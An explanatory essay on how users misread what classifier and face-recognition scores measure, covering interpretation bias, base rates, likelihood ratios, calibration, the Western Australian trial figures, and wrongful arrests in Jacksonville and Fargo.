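# Misreading what a classifier measures: informational mismatch in automated targeting

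## What is an informational mismatch?

An informational mismatch is a gap between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs, or believes the algorithm gives. The user, whether a person or another program, can therefore do the wrong thing even when every calculation is correct. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), by the Carnegie Mellon University philosophers Danks and London, describes the problem using an imaginary monitoring system.

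The system decides where to direct its surveillance resources, such as cameras. One part of it gives each person a "surveillance value", and another part follows the people with the highest values. The term doesn't specify what is being measured. Danks and London list several things it could be: how uncertain the system is about who the person is, how probable it is that the person is doing something suspicious right now, or how closely the person resembles the entries in a large database of past wrongdoers. An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters.

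| Person | Uncertainty about identity | Probability of suspicious activity now | Similarity to past offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor, new to the city, waiting for a bus with a scarf over her face | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| A well-known resident forcing a car door | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| A well-known resident walking home, whose records resemble those of convicted men | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

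A different person ranks highest in each column. A program that receives only one column, under the heading "surveillance value", cannot determine which one it is.

A classifier assigns the values. It is a program that sorts people, images or events into categories, usually by giving each a score. Users often never see the score. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that if a model outputs a probability and the people running it want a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. The alert then goes to a downstream user, the person or program that acts on it.

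Suppose the score measures uncertainty about identity, the threshold is 0.7, and the system raises an alert on the visitor. A false positive is an alert on a case that lacks the property the classifier looks for. This alert is not a false positive, because the system cannot identify her. But an officer who thinks the alert signals a crime in progress will still stop an innocent woman. The developers' tests would count the alert as a success, because they check the classifier on identity.

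### Five sources of bias

Danks and London use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, such as the true frequency of something in a population, or it can be moral or legal. An algorithm can meet a statistical standard while failing moral and legal ones. They identify five sources of bias.

Training data are the most familiar source of bias. A self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only in Pittsburgh will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs. Bias can also come from algorithmic focus, the choice of what information to use. A program that uses legally protected information about people departs from a legal standard, but leaving that information out may make it depart from a statistical standard. Processing bias comes from the algorithm's own mathematics. Designers often introduce it deliberately, for instance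 by choosing an estimator that is slightly off on average but steadier on small samples. Transfer context bias occurs when someone uses an algorithm outside its intended setting, such as using the American car in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left.

Informational mismatch falls under interpretation bias, the fifth source. Danks and London define this bias as "misinterpretation of the algorithm's outputs or functioning" by either a human user or the larger autonomous system that contains the algorithm. They argue that it arises from a mismatch between the information the algorithm produces and the information its user requires, and that this can happen "even within the intended context of operation".

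That last clause separates interpretation bias from transfer context bias. Suppose the monitoring system runs in the city its developers intended, with the same cameras and the same sort of people, and its identity classifier is excellent. Sending the cameras after the highest scores works well if the system is meant to identify unknown people. But if it is meant to catch thieves, the cameras turn away from the man at the car door and follow the visitor. Better training data would not help, and a more accurate identity classifier would, if anything, make things worse, because it would pick out strangers more reliably.

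Danks and London's other example comes from statistics, and it involves people with a good deal of training. A regression predicts a quantity *y* from several inputs by fitting a weighted sum,

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error,

where each weight *b* is a coefficient. Standard methods give a non-zero coefficient to any input that has a statistical association with *y* once the other inputs are held fixed. They do so whichever way the causation runs, and so an effect of *y* will typically get a non-zero coefficient too. Take a regression that predicts the size of a fire from the number of fire engines at the scene. The coefficient on engines will be positive, because large fires bring out more engines, and the prediction may be very good. An analyst who reads the coefficient as the strength of a cause will conclude that engines make fires bigger, and that the city should send fewer.

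Here too, the output is correct but doesn't answer the analyst's question. The coefficient gives the difference in predicted fire size between two scenes that differ by one engine, but the analyst wanted to know how sending one more engine would affect a fire. Danks and London say that reading coefficients as causal strength is "quite common in certain scientific domains", though they give no figures.

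### Terrorists and perimeters

The idea entered the debate on weapons a year later through *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer for policymakers from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The primer adopts the five sources and the definition of interpretation bias almost unchanged. UNIDIR thanks Danks for his input, so the primer is best read as an application of the 2017 paper and offers little independent support for it.

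UNIDIR's first contribution is to make the surveillance example more specific. Danks and London had listed possible meanings without saying which one a system might mistake for another. UNIDIR describes a monitoring system that receives an estimate of "uncertainty about an individual's identity" and treats it as the "probability that an individual is a terrorist". The system therefore treats a gap in its own knowledge as a fact about the person. The less certain it is of someone's identity, the higher the probability it assigns to his being a terrorist, while a known terrorist whom the cameras recognise at once would score close to zero.

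UNIDIR's second example shows that a mismatch can affect categories as well as numerical scores. An autonomous weapon fires on ships that cross a boundary, so it sorts ships by whether they are inside or outside it. The commander wrongly believes that it sorts them into adversaries and friends. This mismatch produces errors in both directions, because the weapon will fire on friendly ships that cross the boundary and not on hostile ones that wait just outside it. The weapon looks badly biased to the commander, though it has applied its rule correctly every time.

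### Is it just user error?

Both works raise an objection to their own accounts. When someone misreads a correct output, the mistake is that person's, and it seems odd to call it a bias of the algorithm. Danks and London grant that one might describe the problem "simply as user error". UNIDIR goes further, conceding that "user failure" is perhaps the more accurate classification of the commander's case.

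Danks and London argue that developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context. A user without such a specification has to guess. UNIDIR argues that failures seldom have a single cause and that one has to look at the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations.

UNIDIR's answer is true, but the objector can accept it and still blame the commander. Danks and London's reply is better, though it works only where nobody stated the meaning. A manual could say that the weapon "fires on any ship that crosses this line". If it did and the commander never looked, this is user error. But if the manual said that the weapon "identifies threats", the commander understood the manual correctly and whoever wrote it is at fault.

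The surveillance case is harder for the objector because the user there is a program, which cannot be negligent in how it interprets a number. It treats the number it receives as whatever its programmers assumed it to be. Whoever connected the two pieces of software did not settle what the number passed between them meant, and it is unclear whether that person counts as a user or a developer. The charge of user error assumes a distinction between developers and users, which may not exist at the point where an autonomous system misreads the number.

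A more general version of the objection is that algorithms are mathematical objects, so only their use can be biased, just as a hammer isn't biased but can be used in biased ways. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, call this the neutrality thesis and reject it, partly because developers build in values when they choose what an algorithm should optimise. That argument alone does not make a misreading the algorithm's fault, but one of their examples comes closer. A university that wants to predict "student success" must replace that vague aim with something it can measure, such as first-year grades or salary after graduation. The output may well still be called "success", and a dean who mistakes it for success does so because she believes the label.

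The objector seems to be right about the word "algorithmic". In the pure cases, the algorithm does not deviate from any standard its makers set for it, and the deviation is in the judgment that the algorithm and user reach together. This point concerns only the error's name, and does not make the error rarer or show that telling users to be careful would prevent it.

### Two rival definitions

Other authors use the term "interpretation bias" for something else, or use a different term for something wider. In Special Publication 1270, its guidance on bias in AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) defines interpretation bias as what can occur when users interpret outputs "according to their internalized biases and views". NIST credits the definition to a 2019 article by Silva and Kenney on digital platforms. In an essay the year before, Silva and Kenney (2018)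 wrote that they had "modified and extended" the model of Danks and London, and the meaning of the term changed along the way.

The two definitions cover different cases. Danks and London's includes an unprejudiced officer who mistakes uncertainty about identity for guilt, but NIST's does not. A judge who knows exactly what a risk score measures, but gives it more weight against defendants he dislikes, meets only NIST's definition. NIST also classifies the term as a human bias and mentions only users. Its glossary has a separate entry, inherited bias, for software that uses the output of other software, but that entry applies only if the first output is already biased. Neither entry covers a correct output that a second program misreads. The closest match in the glossary is probably mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which mode a machine is in and does something that would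 be right in another. The commander at the perimeter has a similar problem. Elsewhere in the same document, NIST comes closer to the 2017 idea, warning that people differ in how they interpret a model's output even when they use the system as intended.

Suresh and Guttag define deployment bias as a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people actually use it. The term covers misreading and much else. Their main example is the risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a person is to commit a future crime. Courts have sometimes used these tools "off-label" to help set the length of a sentence. A judge who does that may understand the number completely but use it for a purpose it was not made for. In that case, explaining the number to him would not fix the problem.

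They also formalise the idea. A model turns data about a person into a prediction, and a function *h* combines that prediction with outside information *z* to yield a decision *d*. Deployment bias arises when *h* does not simply replicate the model's predictions and introduces unexpected behaviour that affects *d*. The notation is useful because it explicitly represents the downstream user's role. But the definition is too broad to be a test for misreading, because an officer who sensibly ignores a false alarm has also failed to replicate the prediction. An informational mismatch is the narrower case in which *h* treats the prediction as a different quantity from the one the model computed.

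### Telling a misreading from a wrong output

In real systems, a bad outcome is often the only thing visible at first, and any of these faults could have caused it. Three questions distinguish the faults.

1. What did the output measure?
2. What did the user take it to mean?
3. Is there evidence of a misreading, or only of a wrong output?

The answer to the first question depends on how the developers built the classifier, especially which events they trained it to predict, whatever they called its output. The second requires evidence about the user, such as testimony, a line of code, or an action that makes sense under only one reading of the output. The third is needed because harm alone doesn't prove that the output was wrong or that the user misread it. Suppose the monitoring system reports 0.90 for a woman whom the city can easily identify from its records. The output is wrong, but an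 operator who sends a camera to find out who she is has read it correctly.

UNIDIR's primer contains one real case to which the questions can be applied, that of algorithms that estimate whether a released prisoner will offend again. According to UNIDIR, users thought the scores showed the likelihood of another crime, but the algorithms predicted the likelihood of another arrest. Arrest was a proxy label, a recorded event used in training in place of the thing of interest. Police watch some groups more closely than others, so arrests are an uneven measure of crime, and UNIDIR blames both the training data and the interpretation of the scores. UNIDIR answers the first question clearly. Its answer to the second is only an assertion, because it cites no ruling, survey or interview to show how judges or parole boards understood the scores.

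Suresh and Guttag discuss the same substitution of arrest for crime and class it as measurement bias, a fault in the choice of labels that exists before any user sees a score. Whether the problem is measurement bias or a misreading depends on what the developers told the courts. A judge misread the score if the developers presented it as a probability of arrest and the judge took it for a probability of crime. If the developers presented it as a probability of crime, the output itself was wrong, and a judge who believed it read it as they intended.

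## What different quantities can a targeting score measure?

A field labelled "score" can hold at least six different quantities. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* names three of them for a hypothetical monitoring system, and the table adds three more.

| Quantity | Formula | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | *s* = *z*₁ · *z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are numerical descriptions of two images | How alike the two images look to this program |
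| Rank | 1 + the number of records with a higher similarity | How many records look more like the submitted image |
| Identity uncertainty | *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of being person *i* | How far the system is from knowing who this is |
| Likelihood ratio | P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if it is false) | How strongly the evidence favours the claim |
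| Posterior probability | P(claim, given the evidence and the base rate) | How likely the claim is to be true |
| Predicted probability of a proxy label | P(recorded event, given the person's data) | How likely it is that a record, such as an arrest, will appear |

An officer deciding whether to stop someone usually wants to know the posterior probability that this is the person the police are looking for. Any of the other five quantities is easy to mistake for that probability.

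### Similarity and rank

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. It compares two photographs by computing the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a web page about a trial discussed below, fairly describes the similarity score as a measure of how closely two facial patterns match, without mentioning probability.

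Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, explain why the similarity score from a face recognition network is not a probability. Developers train these networks to place two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people. This training gets the order right but does not tie any particular distance to a probability, so a similarity of 0.6 can mean a high probability of a match for one pair of faces and a much lower one for another. In one of their tests, a standard method of converting similarity into probability overestimated the chance that Asian pairs matched and underestimated it for white pairs.

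Rank has a different weakness. A search ranks someone first even when the person searched for is not in the database. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched a database of mugshots of about 13,000 Black men. They used ten copies of one network, which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. If the man they searched for was in the database and his photograph was good, the ten copies nearly always ranked the same man first. If he was absent, they ranked an average of 4.3 different men first. Someone who saw only one copy's output could not have seen this disagreement.

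Programs can drop candidates whose similarity falls below a threshold. In its tests of face search algorithms, NIST (2019) calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". In an investigation, the program returns a list for a human examiner however poor the resemblance, and NIST describes the entries as "hypothesized identities". A threshold works only in conditions similar to those in which it was set. Pangelinan and colleagues set one using good photographs, then severely reduced the resolution of the images they submitted. The program then correctly reported fewer than 2% of the enrolled men as being in the database.

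A high rank also doesn't guarantee a high similarity score. NIST found that for at least 5% of images, a search would often rank the right person first, but with a similarity score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one.

### Identity uncertainty

Suppose a monitoring system has tried to identify two people. It calculates a 0.98 probability that Person A is the wanted man and a 0.02 probability that he is one other specific person. It assigns equal probability to Person B being each of eight residents, none of whom is wanted.

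The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. It is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over more possibilities, and its unit is the bit. For B it is

*H* = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle which of the eight residents B is. For A the entropy is

*H* = −(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits.

B ranks first by uncertainty, with about 21 times A's score, even though B's probability of being wanted is zero. Ranking by that probability puts A first.

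No formula can convert the entropy back into the probability. If A's two probabilities were swapped, so that he was the wanted man with probability 0.02 and the other person with probability 0.98, the entropy would still be 0.14 bits, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on which identity each belongs to. A low entropy can therefore mean that A is almost certainly the wanted man or almost certainly not, and no entropy threshold can separate the two cases.

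In some places, people who hide their faces may be wanted more often than people who don't, but defending the ranking on that basis would require data about the population. Bad lighting will raise the entropy just as a scarf will.

Uncertainty is the right quantity for deciding whom to identify next. Asking B for his name would yield three bits of information, while asking A would yield 0.14. High uncertainty is also a reasonable signal that a human should check a prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design in which a yellow flag appears beside any credit or reoffending prediction whose entropy exceeds a threshold. With two possible outcomes, entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the predicted probability is 0.5, so the flag means that the model is close to undecided. But under-represented groups often receive more uncertain predictions,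 so an official who mistook the flag for a warning about the person would be suspicious of the people the model had the least information about.

### Likelihood ratios and the prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio compares how well two rival claims account for the same evidence. Let *H* be the claim that a particular record in a police database belongs to the culprit, and *E* the evidence that a program reports a match between that record and a photograph from the scene. The vertical bar below means "given". The likelihood ratio is

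LR = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

If the program reports a match for 95% of true pairs and for one in a million false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.000001 = 950,000. A reported match is 950,000 times as probable if the record is the culprit's as it is if the record isn't.

*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) distinguishes two ways to calculate a likelihood ratio. Some methods model the measured features, while others first reduce the two sets of measurements to one comparison score. The second approach loses information about how typical the features are. Two photographs of men with ordinary faces might get the same score as two photographs showing the same rare scar, although the scar is much better evidence that both photographs show the same man.

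A likelihood ratio lets the user conclude how far the evidence should move an opinion. It doesn't supply the opinion to start from, and Bayes' rule shows where that comes in. The rule gives the probability of each claim once the evidence is known:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(not *H* | *E*) = P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*) / P(*E*)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*E*), which is awkward to calculate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

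P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = LR × P(*H*) / P(not *H*).

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, which are the odds before considering the evidence. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore the prior odds. For example, a prosecutor might tell the jury that an innocent man's photograph would match only once in a million times, so the chance that the defendant is innocent is one in a million. The first figure is P(*E* | not *H*), the probability of a match given innocence, and the second is P(not *H* | *E*), the probability of innocence given a match. These can be very different, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play basketball professionally.

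The error does little damage in the special case where other evidence had already made it an even bet that the record was the culprit's. The prior odds would then be 1 and the posterior odds 950,000 to 1, so the probability of innocence would be very close to one in a million. In effect, the prosecutor has assumed an even bet without saying so. That assumption may be tolerable when detectives had a suspect before they ran the comparison, but it is badly wrong when they found him through the comparison.

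### A search of ten million records

A hypothetical database holds 10 million records, one per person. Detectives submit a photograph from a crime scene, and a program compares it with every record. The program wrongly reports a match in one comparison in a million. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and if he is, a 95% chance that the program returns him.

Consider 200 such searches. In about 100 of them the culprit is in the database, and the program returns him in 95. Each search also involves 10 million chances of a false match, which produce 10 innocent candidates on average, or 2,000 over the 200 searches. The share of returned candidates who are the culprit is

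95 / (95 + 2,000) ≈ 4.5%.

The odds form gives the same answer. Before the search, the probability that a given record is the culprit's is 0.5 divided by 10 million, or one in 20 million. Multiplying those odds by 950,000 gives 0.0475, which is a probability of about 4.5%. A detective who mistook the false-match rate for the chance of innocence would be more than 99.99% sure that each candidate was the culprit, but would be wrong about 95% of the time.

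The 4.5% is an average over many searches. In a single search, the probability that a candidate is the culprit depends on how many candidates the program returns and in what order. If the culprit always ranks first when the program finds him, the top candidate is the culprit in 95 of the 200 searches, or 47.5%. Even then, the top candidate is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

Testing laboratories often report a different figure, the false positive identification rate. This is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nonetheless return somebody. In the hypothetical search it is

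1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

The same program therefore has an error rate of one in a million per comparison and nearly 100% per search. NPL (2025), a report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, judges police search software per search. If the database has no image of the person, no candidate should score above the threshold. By that standard, the hypothetical program is almost useless without a much higher threshold, which would make it miss some of the culprits.

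Databases of this size exist. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police compare images with more than 19 million custody photographs. If the invented error rates applied to that database, each search would return about 19 innocent candidates and the culprits' share would fall to 2.4%. The real rates may be far better or worse. The calculation also assumes that false matches are independent and equally likely for everyone, but in practice their likelihood varies with image quality and demographic group.

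A candidate can still be a valuable lead. Suppose detectives find phone records that are independent of the face search and 1,000 times more probable if he is the culprit than if he isn't. The odds that he is the culprit rise from 0.0475 to 47.5, and the probability rises to about 98%. In wrongful arrests after face searches, which the next section covers, detectives often did not look for independent evidence.

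### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia ran a live face recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near a marked police vehicle compared the faces of passers-by with an alert list. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported police figures for the first three months, and the Western Australian Police Force has since published totals for the whole trial.

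| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces scanned | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police published the share of scanned faces that triggered a false alert and described it as "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". The last row of the table comes from dividing their own numbers. Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. For someone walking past the van, the chance of a false alarm was about one in 153,000 per scan. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which was about one in 32. If she uses the published figure instead, she commits the prosecutor's fallacy by mistaking a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert for the chance that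 this alert is wrong.

The published figure is also a poor measure of how accurate the alerts are. If the system had raised only the nine incorrect alerts and missed everyone on the list, the error rate per face would still have been 0.00065%. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece about the three-month figures, makes a similar point and asks police to publish both rates. Essex Police in England had one wrong alert in 383,356 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. The system raised 61 alerts in those scans, including the wrong one.

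A third denominator is the number of comparisons, since the program checks each face against everyone on the list. If the list held 4,000 people, the Australian trial involved about 5.5 billion comparisons and produced one error per roughly 600 million comparisons. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the police's 0.00065% a "false match rate", a term that normally refers to errors per comparison. A reader who used that figure in the database calculation above would be wrong by a factor equal to the number of people on the list.

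The rate per alert is uncertain because it is based on only nine errors, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 1.6% and 5.8%. It also depends on who walks past. At the Perth Royal Show the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, far fewer per face than in the trial as a whole. If false alarms occurred there at the trial's average rate per face, one or two of the 15 alerts were wrong, or about 10%. Neither rate shows how many people on the list walked past without an alert.

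Civil liberties groups objected to the police's arithmetic, but one of them made a different mistake by counting arrests that don't lead to convictions as errors by the cameras. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the error rate would be known only once the 122 people arrested had been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But the cameras only estimate whether a face belongs to someone on the list, not whether that person committed an offence, which a court decides. If the system identifies a man correctly and a jury later acquits him, the match was still correct. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers arrested none of the nine people who set off incorrect alerts.

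Identifying someone on the alert list does not establish guilt, because the list included missing people and people who might be a danger to themselves, as well as suspects. Officers located ten people to check on their welfare, and the number of registered sex offenders they identified and spoke to was half the number of alerts, 146. The police state that an alert "is not, by itself, grounds to arrest".

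### When is a score calibrated?

A score is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with what happens. Among all the cases that receive a score of 0.8, about 80% should prove true. In symbols,

P(claim is true | score = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*.

Calibration is separate from accuracy and ranking. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

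Image classifiers usually output numbers that look like probabilities, and the way they produce them shows why the numbers may not be calibrated. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, the last layer of the network computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each category. A function called softmax then converts the scores:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Softmax outputs are always positive and add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the outputs to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A network with doubled scores would choose the same category for every image and be right equally often, but its confidence in that category would be much higher. At most one of the two networks can be calibrated, and softmax alone doesn't show which.

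Researchers commonly summarise calibration in two ways. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* predictions into bands and averages the gap in each band between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |mean stated probability in band *b* − observed frequency in band *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in band *b*. The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both, though the Brier score also rewards a model for telling true cases from false ones, so it does not measure calibration alone.

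Research from 2025 and 2026 finds that classifiers can be overconfident or underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The older networks were typically overconfident, while the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right only 81.8% of the time but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. An operator can't correct these errors by always lowering the stated confidence, because that would make underconfident models' scores less accurate.

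Language models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five of them had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would have earned by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The paper's claim that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weaker than it sounds, because the two models had the same Brier score, 0.103. *ConfidenceBench* did not include the latest models, but *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was also overconfident. On answers where it stated a confidence of 90% or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. The problem is not universal, since Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the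 easier of the two conditions.

A score can rank cases well and still give bad probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate the chance for each. On the 87 problems that passed their checks, the estimates averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Even so, when a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Letting the model choose its own problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because problems chosen for looking solvable will include many that aren't. A mathematician could still sensibly use the estimates to decide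 which problem to try first, but they would badly mislead her about whether to expect a proof.

A predictive tool is also calibrated to a particular outcome, which is whatever its developers recorded. Suppose a program predicts arrest with perfect calibration, so that in each district 30% of the people it scores at 0.30 are later arrested. Suppose also that police arrest half of those who offend in one district and three-quarters in another, and never arrest anyone innocent. A score of 0.30 then means a 60% chance of offending in the first district and a 40% chance in the second. Checking the program's calibration against arrest records would show no error in either district.

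### What happens when the base rate changes

A score that was calibrated during testing can become miscalibrated even if the program doesn't change. Suppose developers test a classifier on a group in which half the people are wanted. It is calibrated for that group, so nine in ten people who score 0.90 are wanted. The police then use it on a street where one person in a thousand is wanted.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the new probability. Write π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one. Dividing the old posterior odds by the old prior odds recovers the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the new prior odds gives

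new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 under the old prior odds of 1. With new prior odds of 1/999, the odds become 9 × (1/999), or about 0.009. The probability that the person is wanted is then about 0.9%, although the screen still displays 0.90.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of wanted and unwanted people have changed, and that the spread of scores within each group is the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that under this assumption the correction doesn't change how well a classifier ranks people. A developer who checks only that wanted people still tend to score higher than others will therefore see no problem, even when the classifier's probabilities are off by a factor of a hundred. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*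 (2025) adds that the correction leaves any error in the original log odds (the logarithm of the odds) unchanged. It therefore can't repair a classifier that was badly calibrated to begin with.

Often more than the base rate has changed, so correcting for the base rate may not be enough. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested this correction on a classifier of mass-shooting risk that had failed on data from a new source. The correction used the true proportions of each risk category in the new data, which nobody would know in practice. The corrected classifier still failed to identify a single case in the highest category, because its scores on the new data no longer separated those cases from the rest.

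## How does a match to an identity become grounds for detention?

Officers who detain someone because of a face search are relying on four claims, whether or not they spell them out:

1. Resemblance: the submitted image looks like a record in the database.
2. Identity: the image and the record show the same person.
3. Responsibility or status: that person committed the offence, or has the legal status the officers are looking for.
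4. Grounds: the law allows the officers to detain that person.

A face recognition program computes only how closely two face images resemble each other. Inferring identity from that resemblance requires a base rate, as in the search of ten million records, and usually some evidence unrelated to faces. Holding the identified person responsible requires evidence about where the image came from and what the person in it did. Detention also requires legal grounds. For a criminal arrest in the United States, police need probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that this person committed a crime.

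The reasoning can fail at any of these steps, and the three questions for distinguishing a misreading from a wrong output apply at each one.

### A correct match to an innocent man

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes how the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested an innocent 38-year-old man, whom the article calls Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but at least one police report survived.

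*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that an offender took Nick's photographs from Facebook and used them on Skout, a dating app. The photographs resembled Nick and were in fact of him, so the face search identified the right man. The investigators then wrongly assumed that he was also the man using the account.

The output was therefore correct, but the detectives treated a match to the face on the account as evidence of who was behind it. Nothing suggests that anyone misunderstood a number. A better algorithm would not have helped Nick, since it would only have matched his photographs more confidently. Evidence about the account itself, such as the device or phone number behind it, could have distinguished him from the offender.

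### The photograph on the fake ID

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo. Police in West Fargo submitted the photograph from one of the fake IDs to Clearview AI, whose program searches billions of images scraped from the internet. The program returned a photograph of Lipps from social media, according to her legal complaint, as summarised in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

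West Fargo passed the result to detectives in Fargo, who thought West Fargo had submitted surveillance photographs of the woman in the banks and had used the state's own face recognition system. Both beliefs were wrong, as Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, he explained that the mistake about the photographs mattered because the photograph on a fake ID does not have to show the person using it.

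This is one of the clearest documented misreadings in policing, because the head of the department described it himself. The output measured how closely Lipps resembled the picture on a card, but the detectives thought it measured how closely she resembled the woman at the counter. They were mistaken about the input to the search, so even a careful interpretation of the similarity score would not have exposed the error.

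It is less clear whether the program's output was also wrong. If the forger had put Lipps's own photograph on the card, the program identified her correctly and her case is like Nick's. If the card showed somebody else, the program returned a lookalike. The West Fargo department stated that Clearview found a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps" (quoted in Sottile, 2026, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*), which fits either possibility. An early account, Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, reported that the search used surveillance video, but the police have since contradicted that.

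The West Fargo and Fargo departments received the same result. West Fargo, which had a fraud case of its own, didn't charge Lipps because it lacked the evidence, while Fargo sought a warrant, which a judge signed on 1 July. So the departments didn't have to treat the result as an identification. Clearview also requires its customers to acknowledge that results are "indicative and not definitive", so it's hard to blame the detectives' error on a vendor overselling its product. But the Fargo detectives received the result second-hand, and it isn't clear what warnings, if any, came with it.

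In March 2026, Fargo's police chief complained in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) that news coverage lacked context, and he pointed to the "checks and balances" in the process, including review by prosecutors. He told CNN that his detectives had taken additional steps "independent of AI". But early reports suggest that the detective mainly compared the suspect's image with Lipps's social media pictures and driver's licence. If the search has returned a lookalike, that comparison tests the resemblance again and adds little evidence of identity. Within days the chief had acknowledged errors, which he attributed to "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight" (Biometric Update, *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*). He also said that the police were still not certain Lipps was uninvolved.

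Lipps sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that no witness from the banks identified her and that she has a neck tattoo the woman in the footage lacked, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. No court has ruled on these claims, and the city has declined to comment.

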